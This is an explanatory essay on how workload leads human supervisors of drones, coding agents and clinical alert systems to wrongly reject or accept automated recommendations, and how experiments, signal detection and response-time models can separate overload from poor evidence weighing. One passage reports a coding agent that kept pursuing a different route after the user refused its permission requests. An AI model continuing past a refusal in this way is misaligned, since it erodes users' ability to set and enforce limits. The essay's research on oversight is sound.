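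Explaining an aid's advice more fully does not always improve decisions. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues let participants check the advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. A fuller explanation reduced checking and removed the extra time that people otherwise spent on high-risk decisions, but it did not make decisions more accurate.

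Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, also found no clear overall improvement in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. They then pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, a fuller explanation made people better at telling good advice from bad, but also more inclined to agree with the aid. People improved by accepting more correct advice, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. This may be specific to the group's task, since the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes work in which people improved at both.

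In the same two experiments, students chose on each mission whether to see the fuller explanation. Asking carried no penalty and the explanation appeared at once, but they asked for it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. About a fifth of the students never asked for it. In the first experiment, which measured expected difficulty, students asked more often on missions they expected to be difficult. People who skip relevant evidence in this way may be saving effort more than time.

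Not everyone who looks at an explanation benefits from it. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that fuller explanations improved accuracy only among participants who were better at controlling their attention. If combining evidence depends on attention, a supervisor with three other vehicles waiting may do it worse than they would with one, so errors in weighing evidence could also result from load.

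## How load can produce a wrong answer from a supervisor able to judge correctly

Load may make a supervisor worse at weighing evidence, but it can also lead to a wrong answer when the supervisor doesn't weigh the evidence. A person with three vehicles waiting may let a request expire, look at only part of the evidence, follow a blanket rule, lose track of which vehicle needs what, leave the advice unread, or answer out of habit. Only losing track of which vehicle needs what requires more than one agent. A single agent can cause the other failures if it sends requests often enough or allows too little time to answer.

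### Six routes from load to error

When a supervisor's attention lapses, the system's default tends to determine whether the error is a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection. Lapses may also come at the worst moments. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a system that continually reassigns tasks as the status of military units changes. The number of items each officer has to monitor depends on the system's output rather than the number of staff, so officers have the least time to intervene when operations are most intense.

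The operator who cancelled a good schedule after two seconds answered on a fraction of the evidence. Cutting an examination short can lead to wrongful rejection or wrongful acceptance. People in a hurry often rely on the machine's advice, which leads to wrongful acceptance whenever that advice is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave an AI's advice more weight under time pressure.

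A supervisor can save even more time by deciding once for a whole class of requests. An operator who cancels every schedule that arrives during a weapon launch, because they cannot check it, will wrongly reject all the good ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users of coding agents who do the opposite. To avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, they switch on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking, and so they accept every wrong action along with the right ones.

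A busy supervisor can also in effect approve an action by ignoring the message that announces it. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) describes an exercise in which four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through incidents in a proposed system where aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only when necessary. One proposal would have had pilots announce each manoeuvre beforehand. A controller said of getting such announcements while busy with an emergency, "I couldn't care less!" The aircraft would have made the manoeuvre anyway. The exercise had no time limit, so the remark is the controller's prediction of how they would behave, not an observation of it.

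Losing context is different because the supervisor still tries to judge the request. An operator who has just identified a contact for the boat may return to the armed drone and forget that it is low on fuel, or that headquarters has changed the priorities. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, participants kept a fleet of simulated drones refuelled. A single drone was easy to follow, but performance dropped sharply when the fleet grew from three to five, and again from five to seven. Participants in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) also reported a higher workload when several events coincided, although in those scenarios at least one drone had also failed to respond correctly. Lost context does not in itself favour either error. An operator will tend to refuse a change if they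 have forgotten why it is needed, and to accept it if they have forgotten the objection to it.

Sometimes the supervisor never considers the advice. A doctor interviewed in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose, getting an alert about resuscitation, and not regarding it as a priority at that moment. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found cases where hospitals had disabled alarms or done without them because nurses had previously been unable to cope with the fatigue. Advice that is never considered has the same effect as rejected advice, so wrongful rejection, or disuse in the broad sense, becomes more likely.

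Repetition can dull attention even if each request leaves enough time, so that the person tends to give whatever answer has become routine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more per visit and when more of them were repeats, but that acceptance of new reminders did not fall over the months. This looks more like an effect of too many reminders at once than of attention dulling gradually. Refusals are also often justified, so lower acceptance does not necessarily mean more errors. By contrast, the software reviewers studied by Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, approved more AI-written code and commented less as they gained experience, but Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the code had improved. *Let the Agent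 Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for blaming load for a wrongful rejection runs as follows:

1. The supervisor had the evidence that the recommendation was correct.
2. Without the load, the supervisor would have judged it correctly.
3. Under the load, the supervisor wrongly rejected it.
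4. Therefore the load caused the error, and difficulty in combining the evidence did not.

The same argument works for a wrongful acceptance, with the obvious changes.

The first premise is easy to get wrong because some experiments create time pressure by taking the evidence away. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), people saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and, after the faces were removed, judged whether they belonged to the same person. Those who saw the faces for two seconds had less evidence as well as less time to think. Software prompts can also omit important evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a request to run a routine-looking setup script in which the prompt shows the command but not the code inside the script. It seems fair to count evidence as available if the supervisor could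 have opened it and would have done so if not rushed, but not if nobody in that position could have found it in a reasonable time.

The second premise is harder to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. People with plenty of time also underuse good advice, as the radiologists did, and *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* describes this as a common finding. The psychologists Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow called performance resource-limited while more effort or attention would improve it, and data-limited once only better data would. A *Course Handout* on their theory quotes their view that most processes have both kinds of region. An operator who takes a minute instead of two seconds may therefore improve a great deal and still make mistakes that more time would not prevent. A single rejection cannot confirm the premise, because people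 don't always answer the same case the same way. Confirming it requires a lower error rate on comparable requests without the load.

It also matters which load is removed. Another minute would help someone who has only glanced at a plan. It may do little for someone whose attention has faded after eighty similar prompts, and it would do nothing for a nurse whose hospital turned off the alarm last week. In the last two cases, "without the load" has to mean without the earlier requests as well.

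The third premise requires the rejected recommendation to have been correct, and logs of rejections don't record whether it was. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) examined why customer support staff had rejected an AI's suggestions and attributed 37.2% of the rejections to operator preferences or optional steps. An operator who skips an optional step has not necessarily made a mistake, even when busy.

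Even if all three premises are true, they support only half of the conclusion. If someone adds up a bill wrongly in a noisy restaurant but would have got it right at home, they have made an arithmetic error, and the noise caused it. Load could likewise make a supervisor combine the evidence badly and so wrongly reject a recommendation.

### Weak and strong readings

On a weak reading, the claim is that load caused the error, however it did so, and the three premises are enough to support this. On a strong reading, the supervisor could still combine evidence properly under load but erred for another reason, such as not having time to look at it. The strong reading also requires the premise that the supervisor gave the right weight to whatever evidence they took in. Both readings imply that less load would have prevented the error. They differ on whether a supervisor who stays busy needs help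 weighing evidence or only help getting to it.

There is good evidence that load can affect how well people weigh information. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, had 48 people each complete 1,600 trials in which they judged whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other while remembering to respond differently to certain targets. A statistical model separated how well people processed the evidence from how much of it they required before answering. When the memory task became harder, people processed the evidence about the aircraft less well, even though the aircraft were no harder to judge. The same may happen to an operator who is keeping another vehicle's problem in mind.

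The effect seems to depend on how demanding the work is. Boag and colleagues note that in simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word, a second task had slowed people mainly because they required more evidence before answering. The pattern was more complicated in *Using response time modeling to understand the sources of dual-task interference* (Palada, Neal and colleagues, 2019), where people with less time became less cautious on their main task but processed its evidence faster, and processed evidence for the secondary task more slowly. A hurried supervisor might therefore judge the urgent launch well and the routine schedule badly.

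Hurry can also distort how people combine evidence that arrives over time. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* (Farashahi, Ting and colleagues, 2018), participants watched red and green dots appear and judged which colour was more common, with deadlines from 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. The latest dots influenced them more than earlier ones, especially when the deadline was tight, although every dot was equally informative. Participants were also less accurate under tighter deadlines when they took the same time to answer. Simulations showed that this drop in accuracy could also arise if people settled for less evidence, so it does not prove that they combined the evidence worse.

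But people can sometimes use several pieces of evidence even under a short deadline. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, asked people to compare two countries on seven economic measures. Some had to count which country was ahead on more measures, and others had to go by the most important measure on which the countries differed. With a two-second limit, the counters, who used all seven measures, did about as well as before, because the display marked each measure with a coloured tick or cross. The others did much worse because they had to search for the information they needed, even though they needed less of it. A different display reversed the result. Counting is easier than weighting each measure by its reliability, but the experiment shows that how much hurry harms people's decisions depends partly on how a system presents its evidence.

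The strong reading therefore may not hold for a supervisor who examines a request under heavy load. It is most likely to hold when the supervisor skips the examination. For example, a user in YOLO mode may be as able to judge commands as ever, but has stopped judging them. The same is true of a supervisor who never consults the advice. In a lapse, the supervisor doesn't weigh anything badly either, but the claim doesn't cover lapses.

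A supervisor who stops examining the evidence early also fits the strong reading if they correctly weigh the part they saw. Suppose a radar reading puts the odds at 3 to 1 against a plan, and a camera image would multiply the odds in its favour by nine. A supervisor who cancels the plan before opening the image has judged correctly on the evidence they saw. However, in the formula for combining log-odds, evidence the supervisor never looked at and evidence they looked at but dismissed both have a weight of zero. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know what the supervisor looked at.

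Lost context and dulled attention may leave a supervisor with too little information, or may make them use the information they have badly. An operator who remembers half of what they knew about a drone may weigh that half perfectly, or may give a vague memory too little weight. Someone reading a fiftieth prompt may skip the important line, or read it and not take it in. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes an aid whose explanations people processed without becoming more accurate. It suggests that keeping track of earlier moves may have used up the working memory they needed to interpret the explanations.

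### Why a hurried supervisor rejects or accepts

Neither reading explains why the hurried operator rejected the schedule when accepting it would have been just as quick. Part of the answer is what happens by default if the supervisor does nothing. When the action proceeds by default, a supervisor who waits for more evidence may lose the chance to stop it. The controllers in the exercise by Dekker and Woods faced this problem when an aircraft lost radio contact. Taking control of all the incoming traffic early seemed hard to justify and too much work, but waiting would leave little time to resolve the conflict. After considering ever narrower interventions, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all. In a system that required their consent, the same indecision would have held the aircraft back.

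The costs of the two errors matter too, as does the share of recommendations that are correct, p. If rejecting a correct recommendation costs C_R and accepting a wrong one costs C_A, a supervisor who must answer without looking loses p × C_R on average by rejecting and (1 − p) × C_A by accepting. Accepting is the better choice when

C_A / C_R < p / (1 − p)

If 90% of recommendations are correct, the right-hand side is 9, so blind acceptance is better unless a wrongful acceptance does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

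A supervisor who has time only for a glance may accept a bad recommendation that they would have rejected after a full check, because a glance usually changes the odds less. Suppose 90% of recommendations are correct, so the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour, and wrongly accepting is as harmful as wrongly rejecting. A full check of a bad recommendation might multiply the odds that it is bad by 30, which brings the odds to 9 to 30, and the supervisor rejects it. A glance might multiply them by only 3, which leaves the odds at 3 to 1 in favour, and the supervisor wrongly accepts it.

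Now suppose the request is for a weapon launch, and a wrongful acceptance does twenty times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The supervisor should approve only if the odds that the recommendation is correct are better than 20 to 1. When it is correct, a full check might raise the odds tenfold, from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1, and the supervisor approves. A glance that only doubles them gives 18 to 1, and the supervisor refuses. The supervisor correctly weighed everything they saw, and was wrong only because they had no time to see more. Hurry should therefore produce wrongful rejections mainly where automation is often wrong or its mistakes are very harmful, and wrongful acceptances where it is usually right and its mistakes do little harm.

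Gegoff and colleagues cite theorists who consider it adaptive to check a reliable aid less often, even though this lets more of its rare mistakes through. It is less clear whether people respond sensibly to the stakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake overrode an AI's advice more often and were more accurate, but in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes tended to defer more to wrong advice, though the difference was not significant. Higher stakes are a reason to be careful, but they are a reason to lean towards rejection only if wrongly accepting a recommendation does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

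A decision may also have different consequences for the supervisor than for the organisation. If an approved plan destroys a drone, everyone will know who approved it, whereas few people will find out that a rejected plan would have worked. That gives a cautious supervisor a reason to refuse. With coding agents, refusing can take more time than approving. One person interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. If every refusal leads to another request, an overworked user has a reason to approve even a doubtful one.

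## Separating the two causes by experimental design and error rates

A log entry for one rejected plan doesn't show whether the supervisor was short of time or bad at weighing evidence. Experimenters can find out by varying the workload and the difficulty of the evidence independently and comparing how often supervisors reject correct recommendations and accept wrong ones.

### Changing the load and the evidence independently

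Researchers can vary the difficulty of the two-vehicle task from Loft's group simply by changing the weights of its three criteria. Tatasciore and colleagues counted a mission as easy if one criterion had most of the weight, as with weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, because participants then only had to see which vehicle did better on that criterion. They counted a mission with weights of 45%, 45% and 10% as hard because participants had to consider two criteria.

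An experimenter could give people easy and hard missions in a quiet session, and again in a busy one where three other vehicles also send requests. Researchers call this a factorial design, because every level of load occurs with every level of difficulty. The extra requests create the load but aren't scored. The scored missions are the same in both sessions, including the map and the recommendation, so that the busy session doesn't contain worse plans.

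The invented figures below show what percentage of correct recommendations people would reject under three different explanations.

| Explanation | Easy, quiet | Easy, busy | Hard, quiet | Hard, busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only difficulty matters | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Busy people refuse a fifth of requests unread | 5% | 24% | 20% | 36% |
| Busy people examine the evidence less well | 5% | 8% | 20% | 45% |

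The main effect of difficulty is the average difference in error rate between hard and easy missions. If it is the only effect, people have trouble combining evidence, and sending them fewer requests won't help. The main effect of load is the average difference in error rate between busy and quiet sessions. When people refuse a fifth of requests unread, load raises the error rate by 19 percentage points on easy missions and 16 on hard ones. The increases are similar because someone who doesn't read a request can't tell whether it is easy.

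Load and difficulty interact if load does much more harm on hard missions than on easy ones. When busy people examine the evidence less well, load adds 3 points on easy missions and 25 on hard ones. The interaction would show that load interferes with examining the evidence, but not whether people weighed it badly or saw too little of it, because hard missions also take longer. A person who stops after five seconds may have finished an easy mission but not a hard one.

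Including missions without any recommendation also helps. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes an air traffic experiment that compared decisions made with an imperfect aid to those on matched trials without it. If busy people choose the right vehicle without a recommendation as often as they do when less busy, but reject more good advice, their difficulty is with the advice and not with reading the map.

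### Asking again without the hurry

The most direct way to test whether more time would have helped is to show the supervisor the same request again without time pressure. But retesting only the requests that the supervisor got wrong would be misleading. Suppose a supervisor rejects each good recommendation with a probability of 10%, busy or not. That supervisor will accept about 90% of the rejected ones on a retest, so the extra time will seem to have corrected nearly all the errors even though it had no effect.

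The experimenter therefore has to retest people on every recommendation, including those they judged correctly, and compare the overall error rates. If people reject 25% of good recommendations when busy and 10% of the same recommendations when unhurried, load accounts for at least 15 of every 25 wrongful rejections when busy. It may account for more, because load could also have prevented some errors that people make when they have time to overthink.

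People may remember their earlier answers, which is a reason to leave a gap between sessions, such as the two weeks or more between readings in the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. If everyone does the busy session first, practice will raise performance in the quiet session and fatigue will lower it. Having half the participants start with the quiet session deals with most of this, unless one session changes how people approach the next. Howard, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *How is multi-tasking different from increased difficulty?*, worried about this effect in their first experiment, in which everyone experienced every kind of load. In their second, one group got an extra task and a separate group got a harder version of a task it already had.

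Trust is harder to hold constant. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people searched for tornado survivors with four or eight simulated drones while software recommended flight paths. The recommendations alternated between good and poor every three minutes. When a mission began with poor recommendations, people rejected more of the good ones over the whole mission, an average of 2.68 compared with 2.05 when it began with good ones. Half the missions at each level of load began with poor recommendations, so this effect didn't distort the comparison between four and eight drones.

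The same experiment had another confound. With eight drones, the search area was almost twice as large but still contained 20 survivors. Participants found fewer survivors, and Hartzler and colleagues think the sparser area was the most likely reason. An experimenter who adds vehicles has to keep everything else about the job the same, including the share of recommendations that are correct, since people have good reason to reject more often if the advice gets worse.

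### Sensitivity and bias

Even in a well-designed experiment, counting wrongful rejections alone doesn't show why they increased. Supervisors may reject more good recommendations because they can no longer tell good from bad, or because they have become more reluctant to accept anything. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same point about people watching for rare signals, who may detect fewer because they have become worse at telling signals from noise or because they have become more reluctant to report one.

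Signal detection theory separates the two causes. It assumes that each recommendation gives the supervisor an impression of how good it is, and that the supervisor accepts it if the impression is above a cut-off. Correct recommendations make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some correct ones fall below the cut-off and some wrong ones land above it. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong recommendations, in standard deviations. Bias (c) is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between those averages.

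*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

If "accept" counts as the yes response, H is the share of correct recommendations that the supervisor accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. The supervisor leans towards accepting when c is negative and towards rejecting when it is positive.

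Suppose that an unhurried supervisor accepts 90% of correct recommendations and 20% of wrong ones. Then d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and c is −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. Under load, the supervisor might change in either of these ways:

| | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Wrongful rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 90% | 20% | 10% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Case A, under load | 75% | 7.4% | 25% | 2.12 | 0.39 |
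| Case B, under load | 75% | 35% | 25% | 1.06 | −0.14 |

The supervisor wrongly rejects a quarter of the correct recommendations in both cases. In Case A, they can still tell correct recommendations from wrong ones as well as before, but they need stronger evidence to accept one, so they also reject more of the wrong ones. In Case B, they have become worse at telling the two apart and make more errors of both kinds, while still leaning slightly towards acceptance. The results of *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* look more like Case B, because time pressure raised the miss rate for dangerous items by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate for harmless bags by 4.0 points.

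Case B doesn't prove that the supervisor weighed the evidence badly, since they may have seen only part of it.

An experiment needs enough wrong recommendations for the formulas to give reliable results. If a supervisor refuses every wrong one, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite. The usual fix, which Tatasciore and colleagues applied, is to replace 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of wrong recommendations. With 20 wrong recommendations F becomes 2.5%, but with only five it becomes 10%. For a supervisor who accepts 75% of correct recommendations, this difference in F alone lowers d′ from 2.63 to 1.96.

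A similar problem arises when the wrong recommendations are too obvious. If people hardly ever accept them, a stronger leaning towards rejection can't reduce that rate much further, so it mainly reduces the acceptance of correct recommendations, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues in which people watched for words that named four-legged creatures. Most of the other words named everyday objects, but for one group some of them named creatures without four legs. When the researchers analysed all the words together, people seemed to lose sensitivity over time. When they compared only the four-legged creatures with the other creatures, they found a shift in bias but no loss of sensitivity. An experiment on supervisors therefore needs wrong recommendations that are plausible enough for people to accept some of them.

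### Requests that nobody answered

In Case C, the supervisor judges the requests they answer as accurately as the unhurried supervisor does, but a fifth of the requests expire unanswered. The measured d′ and c depend on how the experimenter scores the expired requests.

| How the experimenter scores lapses | Correct "accepted" | Wrong "accepted" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
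| As rejections | 72% | 16% | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| As acceptances | 92% | 36% | 1.76 | −0.52 |
| As errors | 72% | 36% | 0.94 | −0.11 |

In a system that requires consent, an experimenter who follows the default counts lapses as rejections. The supervisor then seems to have become a quarter less sensitive and biased towards rejection, although no judgement got worse. Under a veto arrangement, where lapses count as acceptances, the same supervisor seems heavily biased towards acceptance. Counting lapses as errors lowers d′ the most. The way lapses are counted probably mattered little in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, where correct decisions took less than half the time allowed on average, but it could matter a great deal under heavy load. In air traffic simulations that Boag and colleagues review, people who also had to remember a later task failed to answer far more often when deadlines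 were tight.

The same mistake is possible in other fields. *Psychophysics with children* warns that children with attentional difficulties may seem less sensitive than other children in perception experiments only because their attention lapses more often. Lapses may also become more frequent over a long shift. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, lists both lapses and changes in bias as general reasons why people get worse at keeping watch.

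Experimenters should therefore score lapses separately, as Hartzler and colleagues did. They classed a set of recommendations as ignored if nobody responded within a minute, which happened with 4.4% of the sets. But leaving lapses out of d′ can also mislead if people let the difficult requests expire. Suppose half the requests are easy, and the supervisor accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. For the other half, which are hard, the rates are 85% and 35%. These average to the unhurried supervisor's 90% and 20%. If all the lapses are hard requests, the rates among the answered ones become 91% and 16%, and d′ rises from 2.12 to 2.34, so the overworked supervisor would appear to have improved. Experimenters can avoid this by reporting lapses for easy and hard requests separately, and comparing the answered requests only with the same requests in the quiet session.

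Some lapses are recorded in the log as answers. A supervisor who cancels one request in six without reading it, and judges the rest as before, will accept 75% of correct recommendations and about 17% of wrong ones. Wrongful rejection is again 25%, and d′ falls to 1.64 even though the supervisor's judgement has not worsened.

*Psychophysical measurements in children* points out that answers given without attention look like any others in the data. It describes estimating how common they are by including trials that anyone paying attention would get right. For a drone operator, these might include a plan nobody should accept, such as sending a vehicle with an empty tank on a long search, and a plan nobody should reject because it is obviously better than the current one. Both kinds are necessary because an operator who rejects every plan unread will get all the absurd ones right.

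### Why a change in bias does not prove overwork

In Case A, the supervisor can still judge but rejects more. Overwork could cause this, but people also change their bias for other reasons. When students in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues saw advice labelled "somewhat" confident, their bias (c) was −0.23, and when the label was "highly" confident, it was −0.53. Sensitivity did not differ significantly. The time limit was the same for both labels, so the students were responding to the confidence label.

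It takes only a modest change of this kind to produce Case A. For an ideal judge, the best cut-off is

c = ln[(1 − p) × C_A / (p × C_R)] / d′

where p is again the share of correct recommendations, and C_A and C_R are the costs of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection. Moving c from −0.22 to 0.39 at a d′ of 2.12 is the right response if the odds that a recommendation is correct fall by a factor of about 3.6. A supervisor who came to believe that the planner was right 71% of the time instead of 90% would shift by that much, with all the time in the world. So would one who learned that accepting a wrong plan was 3.6 times as costly as they had thought.

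Boag and colleagues also report that people who classified medical images leaned towards whichever diagnosis was more common. In a simulated drone task they describe, people who identified ships by their deck equipment leaned more towards calling a ship a target when the ships had more features to check, so the difficulty of the evidence itself changed the bias. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* suggests that motivation and the perceived demands of a task may also change the bias.

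A shift in bias is better evidence of overwork if it appears when the load rises and disappears when the load falls, while the requests, the reliability of the advice and the consequences of errors stay the same. Participants also need to know that these haven't changed, because a supervisor may suspect that the planner gets worse when many things happen at once. An unchanged bias doesn't rule out overwork, because people who only have time for a glance may get worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones without becoming more inclined to accept or reject them.

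### Ratings, secondary tasks and eye tracking

Workload ratings are most useful for checking that participants in the busy condition were actually busy. In the tornado experiment, the number of drones did not significantly affect how participants responded to recommendations. Average NASA-TLX scores were 51 with four drones and 57 with eight, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants also opened 81% of the sets of recommendations before answering, which Hartzler and colleagues attribute to a fairly low workload. The experiment may therefore have found no effect of overwork because hardly any participants had too much to do.

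Workload ratings can also show strain that doesn't appear in error rates. A supervisor with the same d′ in both sessions but much higher ratings in the busy one may be close to the most work they can handle before d′ falls.

A secondary task measures how much capacity the main work leaves spare. Participants in the experiments by Howard and colleagues kept track of up to four of ten identical moving discs for 15 seconds. In the first experiment, a red frame also appeared every three to five seconds, and they had to press a key when they saw it. The more discs they were tracking, the more slowly they responded to the frame and the more often they missed it. A supervisor who misses such signals while judging plans probably has little attention to spare, even if they judge the plans correctly. But Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, warn that a secondary task can add to the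 workload. The experimenter needs to include it in the quiet session too, or the sessions will differ in that way as well.

Eye tracking could help answer the question that d′ leaves open in Case B. If the deciding camera image was on screen and the supervisor never looked at it, they missed it rather than weighing it badly. If they looked at it for several seconds and still rejected a good plan, lack of access to the evidence is a less likely explanation. People can look at something without taking it in, so gaze data can more easily rule out that a person used some evidence than prove that they did. Logging which screens people open is a cheaper substitute, and would identify supervisors who cancel requests without reading them. Researchers also use pupil size and heart activity as signs of workload, but according to Kuo and colleagues there is no consensus on which of these signals is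 most reliable.

### How close published experiments come

Experiments that cross load with the difficulty of the evidence are rare, and the nearest examples don't ask people to accept or reject recommendations. *Evidence accumulation in a complex task* (Palada, Neal and colleagues, 2016) varied workload and the uncertainty of the decisions while people looked for targets in a simulated drone task. *Understanding the causes of adapting, and failing to adapt, to time pressure* (Palada, Neal and colleagues, 2018) varied how many items people had to classify and how complex each one was. Complexity affected the quality of the information people had, whereas the number of items affected how cautious they were. This suggests that load and difficulty can have separate effects, at least on people's own judgements. *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative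 Missions* crossed time pressure with task difficulty, but did so to compare touchscreens with ordinary screens.

Studies of advice usually vary load alongside a factor other than difficulty. Hartzler and colleagues varied load and whether the recommendations were good or poor, which allows both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections to be counted, but they did not vary how hard a good plan was to recognise. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) varied time pressure and the form of AI assistance, with four conditions including no assistance, and measured accuracy, time and overreliance, but not wrongful rejection. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), time pressure raised an index of pathologists' reliance on AI advice from 0.49 to 0.55, but the index doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

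One likely reason for the gap is the number of decisions such an experiment requires. If an aid is right 90% of the time, participants must handle 200 requests to see 20 wrong recommendations. Testing four combinations of load and difficulty would then take 800 requests, or almost seven hours at 30 seconds each. With an aid that is right only 75% of the time, 320 requests would be enough. Tatasciore and colleagues chose 75% partly to get enough data, but people may trust such an aid less than the more reliable ones they would use at work.

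## What response times reveal: less evidence demanded, or evidence gathered more slowly

A supervisor who misjudges more recommendations may have stopped looking too soon or had trouble with the evidence. Error rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but answer times help, because someone who stops looking early answers faster than usual, while someone who struggles with the evidence tends to answer more slowly. Researchers quantify this difference by fitting evidence accumulation models to people's answers and answer times together.

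### How evidence builds up to an answer

In the diffusion decision model, a person keeps a running total of the evidence. Each piece moves the total up if it favours accepting a recommendation and down if it favours rejecting it. The evidence is noisy, so the total fluctuates. The person accepts when the total reaches an upper boundary and rejects when it reaches a lower one.

The drift rate (v) is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer. It is high when the evidence is clear and the person gives it their full attention. The threshold (a) is the distance from the midpoint to either boundary, and it is higher for a cautious person. The starting point is where the total stands before any evidence arrives, so someone who expects bad advice may start closer to the lower boundary. Non-decision time is the time the person needs to take in the display and press the key,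 on top of the time spent deciding.

If the total starts at the midpoint and the amount of noise is set to 1, which only fixes the scale for v and a, then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. An unhurried supervisor with v = 1 and a = 1.1 is right 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)) = 90% of the time, and takes 1.1 × 0.80 = 0.88 units of time on average. A unit could be a second or ten seconds. The table shows what happens if one quantity changes and the others stay the same, assuming that wrong recommendations are as easy to recognise as correct ones.

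| | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Mean time to accept a correct one | Mean time to reject a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 90% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Half the threshold | 75% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Half the drift rate | 75% | 25% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Starting point nearer rejection | 75% | 4% | 1.11 | 0.58 |

Halving the threshold and halving the drift rate have the same effect on errors, so sensitivity (d′) falls equally in both cases. Response times distinguish them, because the supervisor with the lower threshold answers about four times as fast as the one with the lower drift rate. The supervisor in the last row starts about two-fifths of the way towards rejection. They wrongly reject as many good recommendations as the other two, but take about half as long to do so as to accept a good one.

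Average times can still be misleading because several quantities may change at once. If the drift rate halves and the supervisor also lowers the threshold from 1.1 to about 0.97, the average time stays at 0.88 while accuracy drops to 73%. Researchers therefore fit the whole spread of answer times, separately for right and wrong answers.

Most of the experiments on simulated operators use a different version, the linear ballistic accumulator, from Brown and Heathcote's *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (2008). Each possible answer has its own total, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches its threshold first. Each total starts at a random height and rises in a straight line, at a speed that varies from one decision to the next. The right and wrong answers have separate drift rates. The gap between the two rates measures how well the person processes the evidence,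 and the sum of the rates measures how much processing they do. Someone who tries harder under pressure may raise both rates and still make more mistakes if the gap narrows.

### More ships, or less time for them

Both versions of the model described the results well when Palada and colleagues tried them on their simulated drone task, even though such models were built for choices of about a second. People in the task took more than two seconds per decision, several possible targets were on screen together, and a navigation task kept interrupting them.

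In later experiments on time pressure, reported in *Prospective memory in the red zone* (Strickland, Elliott and colleagues, 2019), participants watched ships cross the view of a drone's camera. A ship counted as a target if it had enough features, such as masts and cranes, and participants had to classify every ship before the group left the screen. When as many as five ships appeared at once, participants lowered the amount of evidence they required before deciding, and the number of ships they failed to classify rose only slightly.

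A short deadline hurt performance more than extra ships did. When participants had only six seconds, their accuracy on target ships fell to about chance, whether there were two, three or four ships. In the fitted model, evidence for the wrong answer built up much faster than when they had more time. Palada and colleagues concluded that people had failed to take in the ships properly and that extra effort made up for only part of this. Adding ships and shortening the deadline both leave less time per ship, but people could adapt to the extra ships by being less cautious and had no comparable way to adapt to the deadline.

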